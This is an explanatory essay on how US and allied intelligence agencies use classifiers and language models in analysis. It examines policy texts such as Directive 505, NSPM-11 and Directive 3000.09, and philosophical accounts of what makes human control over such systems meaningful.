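# Human control and embedded bias in automated intelligence analysis

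## How machines took on part of intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgements for people who must decide or act. Specialists do this work inside government agencies, the best known of which is the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the United States. Over the past decade, these agencies have passed a growing share of the work to automated analysis systems, meaning software that detects, ranks, summarises, predicts or drafts. Some of these systems pick out vehicles in satellite pictures. Others are language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and can draft a report.

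### From a question to a report

*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pseudonym Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to gather information they cannot get themselves and to interpret it. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so a case officer recruits someone who does. For more than 80 years American agencies have organised this work as an "intelligence cycle", which *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) divides into collection, processing, analysis and dissemination.

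Suppose a defence minister wants to know whether a neighbouring state is about to move missile launchers towards the border. That question already limits the search to launchers rather than troops, and to this border rather than another. Collectors then point satellites, intercept radio traffic and ask human sources. During processing, someone translates the intercepts, marks the vehicles in the pictures and files everything by place and date so that it can be used. An analyst reads the processed material and decides what it means. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, calls this part sensemaking. It includes spotting patterns, forming hypotheses, choosing between rival interpretations, judging how confident to be and bringing dissent into the open. The result goes out as a report, and American analysts call its main conclusions key judgments.

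The stages of intelligence work are less distinct in practice than on paper. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners, calls the clean separation of collection from analysis a fiction, because deciding which information to believe, and how much weight to give it, is itself analysis. This matters more once software handles the early stages, because a program that sorts incoming reports is then doing some of the analysis.

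### What software does at each stage

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery and maps for the US government, wants a service that continuously offers its collection managers options for tasking satellites, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, may use AI to choose new surveillance targets. The civil-liberties group ACLU (2024) suggests this in a request for the agency's records, but it also complains there of how little the public knows, so this use is possible but not documented.

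The evidence is firmest for processing. NGA runs programs that find and identify objects in imagery and video, then send the detections to other military systems. The CIA's recent AI projects have covered translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* describes work by NSA researchers on sorting large numbers of documents so that analysts see the important ones and skip the irrelevant ones.

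Software then moved closer to the analyst's own work. Around 2020, *The Analytic Edge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, went through an analyst's day task by task and listed what AI could take over. It could rank incoming reports by the analyst's stated priorities, or recommend reports based on past searches. It could tag each report with times, places and people, and link records into a network of people, organisations and events so that the analyst could see who was at the centre. It could also learn what normal activity looks like at a site and flag departures from it. CSIS wrote nearly all of this in the conditional, but by June 2026 Pfaff, who teaches at the US government's National Intelligence University, was writing in the present tense about language models that filter large datasets, translate foreign reporting, summarise and generate hypotheses.

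### How a classifier scores and how a language model writes

Two kinds of program do most of this, and they go wrong in different ways.

A classifier sorts items into categories. To build one that finds missile launchers, people first label thousands of small image tiles "launcher" or "no launcher". The program turns each tile into numbers and combines them using a large set of adjustable weights to produce a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are worthless. Training compares each score with the human label and adjusts the weights to move the score toward 1 for launchers and toward 0 for everything else. After enough adjustments, the scores separate the two groups, and the program can score images that no person has looked at.

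Someone then has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. With the threshold at 0.9, a tile that scores 0.85 does not reach the analyst. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 lets that tile through, along with more grain lorries. A lower threshold therefore means fewer misses (launchers that go unflagged) but more false alarms (flagged items that are not launchers). The score also looks like a probability but may not be one. A score of 0.9 means a nine in ten chance only if someone has checked that about nine in ten of the tiles with that score show launchers.

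Everything the classifier has learned about launchers comes from the labelled examples. An NSA researcher quoted by GovCIO Media says that a facial recognition program trained only on pictures of people with a certain skin colour or type of hair behaves unpredictably on everyone else. Labels are also expensive. CSIS notes that a company can hire casual workers to label its data, whereas classified data needs staff with security clearances, who label it mostly by hand. NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling, and it wants to turn the observations its analysts already log, such as a routine note about a vehicle, into more labels for training later models.

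A language model is first trained on a different task, predicting what comes next in a text. Developers split a very large body of text into short pieces, each a word or part of one. Given the pieces so far, the model computes a probability for every piece that might come next, and training adjusts its weights so that the actual next piece gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label the text at this stage, because it already contains the correct next piece. Further training, on examples of good responses and on ratings of the model's attempts, teaches it to follow instructions. When the model writes, it computes these probabilities, the software picks a piece and adds it to the text, and the calculation repeats.

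If the analyst on the launcher question pastes forty intercepts into a language model and asks for a summary, the model generates new text shaped by both the intercepts and patterns from its training. The summary may be excellent, but it may also omit the one intercept that contradicts the rest and still read just as smoothly. If it contains the phrase "probably preparing to move", the model generated "probably" the same way it generated every other word. As with the classifier's score, there is reason to trust that word only after someone has compared such phrases with what later happened.

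Developers can also run a language model in a loop with tools, so that it searches a database, reads the results, chooses the next search and continues until the task is done. Such a system is usually called an agent.

### How far automation has gone

In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, announced that the agency was sending out intelligence under a standard template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that Whitworth described these products as "100 percent machine-generated", and that the label is meant to tell commanders, the defence secretary and the president what they are reading so that they can ask further questions. The template is more specific, with a matrix that shows whether a machine did the exploitation (working out what the image shows) or the dissemination. NGA told the outlet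 that it could not release the template or its full wording, so outsiders cannot tell how many products fall under each heading.

"No human hands" also describes only the last stage of the process, because people decided what the models should look for and labelled the examples. Whitworth wanted analysts with decades of experience to keep refining the models, and added that a human may need to double-check in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

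On 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Accounts of the speech disagree about how much people were involved in the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as its title does, and The Decoder, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that hosted the speech, calls it only "AI-assisted" in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blogger's account and the weakest of these sources, links the report to the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies. If that is right, the report may have been a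 write-up of collected information rather than an analyst's assessment. It is safe to conclude that software produced the text, but it is still unclear whether a person chose the material or checked the result before it went out.

Ellis was more specific about plans. The CIA is to have AI "coworkers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years, and its officers are to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, with the AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Ellis said the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts", yet it is to help write the key judgments, as well as tidy the prose and check it against the agency's tradecraft standards. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the key judgments are the thinking, or at least the part of it that the reader sees, and whoever writes the first draft of a conclusion has a large say in what it is. Pfaff likewise calls generative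 AI a co-author of analytic reasoning that affects how a problem is framed before anyone has reached an answer.

The most widely used system is a military one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings many kinds of data together. It is broader than NGA Maven, the imagery software described above, but both grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how US forces used the Maven Smart System in the air campaign that began in February 2026. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders could then have it list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. It also proposed which unit should strike and with what weapons. After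 a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Much of that is weapons work, but the list at its centre is a product of analysis. Listing a building as a missile battery requires a judgement about what the building is, and ranking it requires another. The same campaign included a strike on a school in Minab. According to a preliminary military assessment, US intelligence maps had not shown that the site had been converted to civilian use.

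Use of the Maven Smart System has since spread quickly. The Pentagon's AI chief estimates that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). More than 100,000 personnel were using it by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Poland has also signed a contract for it, according to a 30 November report (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Semafor reported that Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024, though much less is public about its purposes.

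The analyst's job is changing too. Grunspan and colleagues, who come from the CIA's digital innovation directorate, expect officers to move from handling data to overseeing the systems that handle it, and later to working with AI as a strategic partner. People would still make the final decision. Novelly (2026) reported in *Want to join NGA?* that NGA already wants recruits with AI skills and is retraining its current staff.

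### Why agencies automate

Officials most often justify using machines by the volume of data. NGA expects its data to as much as triple within five to ten years as new government and commercial satellites come into service. The next reason is speed, and the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). Rivalry with China makes both reasons more pressing. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in June 2026 that the agency would take "smart risks" because no approach is risk-free (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the agencies could become obsolete if they don't change.

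No staff could look at every frame from every satellite, so agencies need some way to choose which ones a person sees. That need does not show that software chooses well, and agencies publish little evidence on the question. NGA claims that models meet or exceed human accuracy in detecting and tracking objects, but it gives no test results. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that agencies are now held back by how much they can prioritise and interpret in time, not by how much they can collect. If so, easing that limit would mean giving software some of the work that requires judgement.

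Officials insist that people still make the judgements, and they back this with rules on human involvement. Ratcliffe told the same audience that "only people can decide which path to follow". The NSA's deputy director, who wants the agency to have access to all models, says in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that no model can replace an analyst's creative thought.

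Whether they hold in practice depends on three questions. The first is who directs the analysis. When an analyst signs a draft that software wrote from reports that software ranked, how much of the result comes from the analyst's own reasons and knowledge? The second is who frames the analysis, since somebody chose the question, the labels and the threshold before the analyst began, and somebody has to keep them up to date. The third is what counts as neutral. A product made without human intervention may be free of an analyst's prejudices, or it may reflect the choices of people its reader doesn't know.

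## What governments promise about human involvement

Governments use several phrases to promise that people will stay in charge of AI, and these phrases mean different things. Some specify where a person takes part in a process, while others concern how well that person thinks or who is accountable for the result. An agency can keep one of these promises without acting on the others.

### In, on and out of the loop

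Suppose a program flags a vehicle as a missile launcher and drafts a warning to the defence minister. With an analyst in the loop, the program sends the warning only if the analyst approves it. With an analyst on the loop, the program sends it automatically while the analyst watches and can stop or withdraw it. With the analyst out of the loop, the program sends it and nobody can intervene.

The difference is clearest when the analyst does nothing. With an analyst in the loop, no warnings go out, whereas with an analyst on the loop, they all do, including false alarms. Neither arrangement guarantees that the analyst thinks about the warnings, since an analyst who approves four hundred in an afternoon is as much in the loop as one who spends the afternoon on a single warning.

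These terms are most familiar from debates about weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches them to Pentagon categories. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. "On the loop" corresponds to operator-supervised weapons, which select their own targets but which a person can halt. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's latest revision, US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, and the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

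The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement need not mean hands-on control. A commander can exercise it beforehand by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, so a weapon with nobody in the loop can meet the standard.

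By the same reasoning, an agency could claim appropriate judgement in analysis because a senior analyst once chose the model, the search area and the threshold, even if nobody read the warning before it reached the minister. The Pentagon has disclosed little about its use of the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders have little chance to see how it applies the word "appropriate". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that a Senate defence bill would write the phrase into law, again without defining it.

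Human accountability means that someone will answer for the result afterwards. An agency director can be accountable for a machine-generated report they never saw. The prospect of blame may well lead the director to insist on checks, but it doesn't give anyone the knowledge or authority to change a particular report, which real control would require.

### What Directive 505 requires of analysts

Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is the main public text on AI in US intelligence. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, then the director, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration.

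Only a few lines cover people. Staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes derived from AI. They must understand the appropriate use of each system they work with and be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its recommendations and findings.

The last of these is the most valuable to an analyst because it adds a power to the responsibility. But the directive does not require analysts to use that power, so one who never challenges anything still complies. The words "when appropriate" follow the list of powers, and the directive does not specify who decides when that is. It also sets no minimum time for review. The power covers only what the system puts forward, so if a ranking program places an important intercept four-thousandth in the queue, the analyst may never see it. The directive also does not require an analyst to approve a product before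 it goes out, so it does not put a person in the loop in the strict sense.

Agencies must also tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when data they receive was "produced or substantially influenced" by the agencies' AI. The "machine-generated" label on some NGA products is a disclosure of this kind. An agency may omit the notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it, and in intelligence work those exceptions could cover a great deal. The directive does not define "substantially influenced". A summary that a language model drafted surely qualifies, but it is much less clear whether the phrase covers a report that an analyst wrote unaided from twenty documents that software had picked out of twenty thousand.

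Apart from its rules on risk management, Directive 505 does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who consults a free chatbot for background reading may therefore have no duty under the directive to tell readers about it.

The directive also requires agencies to audit their AI periodically, test it for unexpected shifts in performance and enter each model in a central registry. They must keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable. In the launcher case, this would let the analyst trace a summary back to the forty intercepts behind it. Agencies can waive minimum risk practices, but must report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days. Nearly all of this checking is internal. Agencies audit their own systems, and the directive requires only that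 their own staff be able to review and verify the results.

### Discriminatory bias and analytic bias

Directive 505 has separate rules for discriminatory bias and analytic bias. It prohibits "unlawful discriminatory bias" in the agencies' AI, citing equal-employment law among other rules. Its one sentence on analytic bias refers the reader to Directive 203, the agencies' standards for analysis. Those standards require analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations, to explain their uncertainty and to consider alternatives.

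The split exists because discrimination is a legal wrong done to a person, while analytic bias is a way of being mistaken about the world. Bias embedded in a system may fit neither rule well. Suppose a team trained the launcher classifier almost entirely on pictures of desert. The program will tend to miss launchers parked under trees, whichever analyst uses it. Nobody has suffered unlawful discrimination, and the analyst may have reasoned well from the detections that arrived, with no way of knowing what the training pictures looked like.

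Two other provisions partly fill this gap. Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that analysts can meet the standards in Directive 203, which puts some of the burden on the people who build the system. Agencies must also prevent, identify and mitigate "unintended bias", and tell users how to report it. That phrase is broad enough to cover the desert pictures, but the directive doesn't define it and so provides no test of whether an agency has looked hard enough.

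The Trump administration amended Directive 505 to match its orders ending diversity programmes. The original version of ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* differs little from the amended one. The amendment removed the intelligence community's diversity chief from the list of officials who deal with AI bias but kept the ban on discriminatory bias word for word.

### What changed when NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25

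Directive 505 relies on National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which President Biden issued in October 2024. The memorandum directed agencies to adopt AI while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. A companion framework prohibited some uses, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). One prohibition barred agencies from issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers that they were.

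On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded both documents and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to speed up their use of AI. The phrase "human oversight" appears in it once, in a complaint that competitors use AI with little regard for such oversight.

NSPM-11 instead relies on accountability through the chain of command. "Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" remain responsible for ensuring that their organisations respect the Constitution and the privacy of American citizens, and do not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. These obligations concern whether a use of AI is proper, so an agency head could satisfy all of them and still send the president a mistaken assessment that nobody had checked. Directive 505 is closer to the analyst's work because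 it makes staff answerable for the analysis itself.

NSPM-11 also requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This resembles having a person on the loop, except that the person may monitor the system as a whole rather than each report it produces.

The memo does not define "ideological bias", although the ban depends on some idea of what a neutral system would be. Another clause directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, which include this ban. A supplier could therefore lose government business over a standard it has to guess at. The White House's *Fact Sheet* accuses NSM-25 of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" but gives no example.

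EPIC, a privacy group, argues that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and gives agencies little information on how to respect them. EPIC also objects that the memo refers to the privacy of American citizens, although the law protects many noncitizens too. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, rejects that reading. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he argues that because the government depends on models it did not build and cannot replicate, it needs ways to test them, monitor them and cut them off when they go wrong. He sees NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing in the same piece, finds more continuity than change, since Biden's memo also kept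 humans responsible and accountable. Horowitz questions whether this administration will carry the policy out, because accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

Horowitz seems right about accountability and EPIC about procedure. The procedures probably matter more to an analyst. Analysts were accountable for their reports long before either memo, but a rule requiring a warning on fully automated reports changes what readers see. However, EPIC was judging NSPM-11 before officials had worked out the details. The memo gave them 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with implementation and reporting requirements. It also called for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules.

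### Whether the two directives have been revised

Directive 505 requires the agencies' risk rules to include, at a minimum, the use restrictions and practices in NSM-25 and its framework. But NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". If Directive 505 counts as associated guidance, its provisions on rejection and disclosure are also rescinded.

The directive probably still stands, because it rests on the National Security Act and other laws, not on Biden's memo. NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to update their existing policies, which would be odd if those policies had just lapsed. ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes number 505, though an archive is weak evidence of what is in force. If the directive stands, analysts can still reject a machine's findings, but the minimum practices meant to accompany that power are in documents the president has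 withdrawn.

No revised Directive 505 appears to have been published by early December 2026, though one could come soon. The intelligence director must by law review the agencies' AI policies at least once a year, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. In March, ODNI was already drafting a policy framework to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). The earlier amendment gives reason to doubt that officials update such texts carefully, because it left in place a reference to Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI, which Trump had revoked on his first day back in office.

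NSPM-11 set a 90-day deadline for a new version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which passed on 3 September 2026. The latest public version still appears to be the one from January 2023. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, had questioned whether the deadline allowed enough time to analyze the risks to US troops. In his letter, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from systems that recommend targets.

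Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed in March that a Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgement. Later evidence points the other way. Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, which contains the requirement, in June, which suggests that the directive was still in force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* said in July that it was last updated in January 2023. Leaving a requirement out of a memo does not repeal it, although staff may take the omission as a sign of how much their leaders care about the requirement.

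Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, so software that only lists and ranks targets for a person to consider is largely outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted this proposal in the revised directive, some of the analytic work that the Maven Smart System now does could come under the requirement of appropriate human judgement.

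### Earlier principles and allied standards

The US intelligence agencies had made a softer promise in 2020, in the *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. They committed to tempering "technological guidance with the application of human judgment", especially where an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. They also committed to taking "affirmative steps" against bias, without distinguishing between types of bias. The principles are general norms and do not change any law or policy. Directive 505 later strengthened them by making adherence to the agencies' AI ethics guidance one of its minimum safeguards for privacy and civil liberties.

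In February 2021, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its own paper on the ethics of AI, *Pioneering a New National Security*, which is likewise a statement of principle. It holds AI to the tests of necessity and proportionality that already govern British surveillance. Those tests concern whether the agency may use a system, but an analyst could still find it hard to overrule a system that passed them.

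The UK Ministry of Defence has a more formal rulebook, JSP 936, whose standard is "appropriate human oversight". It applies to the ministry but not to GCHQ, which answers to the foreign secretary. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, presents this wording alongside the ministry's broader policy, which promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility.

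Oversight is the weakest of these terms, since a person can oversee a process without deciding anything in it. Meaningful control sounds the most demanding, but the British policy explains it as involvement that suits the context, which is much less than the phrase seems to promise. NATO asks for both judgement and responsibility. All three standards depend on the word "appropriate", as the American ones do. The word allows a single text to cover both a translation tool and a missile, but it also allows an agency to decide afterwards that whatever level of involvement it had was appropriate.

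The four US texts differ most on the power to reject outputs and on disclosure, where Directive 505 is the most specific. None guarantees analysts a minimum time to review an output. Any measurements they require are of the machine, and no agency has to record how often its analysts change or reject the machine's outputs.

| | Directive 505 | NSPM-11 | Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | 2020 principles |
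|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Presence** | No required approval step; AI must "enable and enhance" staff decisions | No required approval step; leaders are accountable | "Appropriate" judgement over force; no person in the loop required | Human judgement tempers the machine's guidance |
| **Power to reject** | Yes, "when appropriate" | Ability to take corrective action on a system | Operators can deactivate the system | Implied at most |
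| **Time** | No minimum for review | No minimum for review | No minimum for review | No minimum for review |
| **Information** | Outputs traceable to inputs where practicable | Monitoring of a system's operation and outcomes | Interfaces that trained operators can readily understand | "Appropriate" transparency about methods |
| **Training** | Staff must have AI skills and know each system's proper use | A curriculum, due within 120 days | Training for operators | None specified |
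| **Disclosure** | Recipients told of substantial AI influence, with exceptions | None to readers of intelligence | None to readers of intelligence | To the public and customers, within security limits |
| **Measurement** | Periodic audits and continuing tests of the AI | Standard test methods, due within 120 days | Testing of the weapon | A general commitment to rigour |

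## When human control counts as meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control", which now appears in British defence policy, began as a demand about weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, dates its use as an international principle from the group's 2014 briefing paper for an international meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Article 36 argued that law and practice already assumed human control over when, where and how armed forces use weapons. In its example, which later writers have kept using, a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing else, has no meaningful control over the weapon.

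The phrase "meaningful human control" has spread, but governments still have not agreed on how to define the control they want to keep. By November 2015 nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States has repeatedly rejected meaningful human control as a standard. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks American officials have sometimes read "control" too narrowly, as if it meant operating the machine by hand.

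### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. They built on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that a person must have "guidance control" over an act to be morally responsible for it. Guidance control has two requirements. First, the process leading to the act must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason against the act would normally stop it. An agoraphobe who knows they should go out to help a stranger, but can't leave the house, doesn't meet this requirement. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out acts that result from brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process by which people decide, and they adapt the two requirements to it,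 calling them "tracking" and "tracing".

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. Suppose rain stops play in the Wimbledon final and the BBC shows last year's final instead. A viewer who thinks the match is live sees Federer serving for the title, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. Play then resumes and Federer does win. The belief is true and the viewer had good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

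For the program that searches for missile launchers, the idea gives two conditions:

- If there were launchers at the site, the program would report launchers.
- If there were no launchers at the site, the program would not report any.

Both have to hold across a range of circumstances, including ones that haven't come up yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was only detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. They accept that real systems work with probabilities, so people have to decide how much reliability a given purpose needs.

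On the human side, tracking likewise means that the system would behave differently if the relevant people had different reasons. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classic control theory in engineering, which looks at the causal link between controller and machine. An analyst can operate a program all day without its results reflecting anything the analyst cares about. The relevant reasons may also belong to designers, lawmakers or anyone else along the chain, so a program that nobody operates can still closely track its designers' reasons.

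Sometimes a person's reasons do not determine which option to choose. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, where neither is better but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Similarly, the launcher program's threshold trades misses against false alarms, and the minister's reasons may not favour either a higher or a lower setting, yet the program needs a number. Tracking can then show at most that someone chose the number knowing the trade-off and could change it if the reasons changed, not that the number is correct.

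Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be too impaired to be in control during the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

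A team can have both kinds of understanding and still fail the tracing condition if no one person has both. For example, the developers of the launcher program might know that they trained it on desert pictures but assume that analysts will catch its mistakes in forests. The analysts might know that they answer for their reports but assume that the program works everywhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

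### Conditions that people can check

Tracking and tracing are abstract, and several organisations have proposed conditions that are easier to apply. DiNapoli compares four sets, all written for weapons. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked for full awareness of the target area, active thought about the attack, enough time to deliberate and a quick way to call it off. A year later the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed and conscious decisions, a tested weapon and trained operators, but its list is the only one of the four that does not require a power to intervene. Article 36's list, from 2016, includes predictable and transparent technology, while the Red Cross added limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate.

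Work outside the military has added to these lists but has not produced an agreed one. *Human-controllable AI* stresses that a person's decision must take effect. If a doctor disputes a program's diagnosis, the program must accept the correction, and the corrected result must be the one that counts. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of writing on medical AI, found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential. Tracing appeared in 17 of the works it covered and tracking in 12. Some of the others listed more concrete conditions, such as audit trails and systems that can explain their outputs to their operators.

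The lists differ partly because control serves more than one purpose. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) says that "meaningful human control" is supposed to refer to the kind of control that prevents "responsibility gaps", in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did. A list written for that purpose will put records and clear roles first. An agency that mainly wants fewer mistaken reports would care more about whether analysts have the access and time to read the original intercepts.

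### Control over a belief

A person can prevent a weapon's harm at the moment of release by not firing. Analysis has no single moment like this. If the launcher program's finding reaches the minister, it may affect a troop movement this week, a negotiation next month and a budget next year. Other analysts may cite it, and their reports will then look like independent confirmation. Even if the agency withdraws the original report, it can't undo the conclusions people have already drawn from it.

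Pfaff warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative, and may then spread an "illusion of understanding" as they share their work. If so, rejecting an AI draft doesn't fully remove its influence, because an analyst who has read a fluent account of the launchers may keep interpreting the evidence the same way.

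Analysis also needs a different kind of control from weapons. A commander wants a weapon to do what the commander intends, but a minister who dictates an assessment's conclusion ruins it, because wanting a quiet border is no reason to believe the border is quiet. Tracking suits this purpose fairly well, since it began as a theory of knowledge. Applied to a belief, it requires the conclusion to follow the evidence, so that a different set of intercepts would have led to a different judgement. People's aims should instead guide which questions they ask and how much risk of a false alarm they accept.

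If intelligence is a delegation, as Martin argues, an analyst who hands part of the reading to software is delegating again. The minister can ask the analyst why the report uses the word "probably", but the answer is useful only if the analyst knows more than the fact that the software produced it.

### Whether the power to reject amounts to direction

Officials who promise that people remain in charge often rely on an argument like this:

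1. The analyst has the power to reject or change an output before it goes out.
2. Someone with that power who lets an output through has chosen it.
3. Whoever chooses the output directs the analysis.
4. So the analyst directs the analysis.

This argument has some merit. An editor who prints a reporter's story unchanged still controls what the newspaper says, provided the editor would have stopped a bad story. Similarly, an analyst who rarely rejects a system's output may simply be working with a good system. But the argument doesn't address whether the analyst would reject bad output, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

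An analyst with a long queue who signs the launcher warning after one minute still has the formal power to reject it. But a minute is enough to notice a misspelt place name, not to compare the draft with forty intercepts. The analyst would have signed a mistaken draft just as readily, so signing was hardly a choice. How much time is enough depends on the check, and an imagery specialist may need only seconds to see that a supposed launcher is a grain lorry. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists short decision times among the reasons why simply putting an operator in the chain is too loose a requirement. It also mentions the limited knowledge that a system gives its operator and the biases that come from how it presents information.

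Those two problems remain when there is plenty of time. Another analyst might have a full day, good training and complete authority, but only the machine's summary to read, and that summary omits the one intercept that contradicts the rest. However carefully this analyst reasoned, the judgement would be the same whether or not that intercept existed. The Wimbledon viewer, who was also watching attentively, was in the same position, and the launcher judgement could likewise turn out true by luck. Access to the original intercepts would help if the analyst had some reason to look at them. In a sense the analyst still chooses the output, but does so from evidence the software has already selected.

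Human control can exist without an analyst who approves each output. Suppose no analyst handles a program's daily count of aircraft at a known airfield, but a team writes the program's rules, tests it on that airfield in every season, audits a sample of the counts each week and can change or stop the program. The team could satisfy both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, provided one of its members understands the program's limits and accepts responsibility for the counts. But the team's control extends only as far as its testing. If someone uses the counts to judge whether the air force is preparing for war, the team's audits provide little evidence about whether that inference is sound. The CIA report that Semafor describes as written without human involvement might be a product of this kind, but too little is public to tell.

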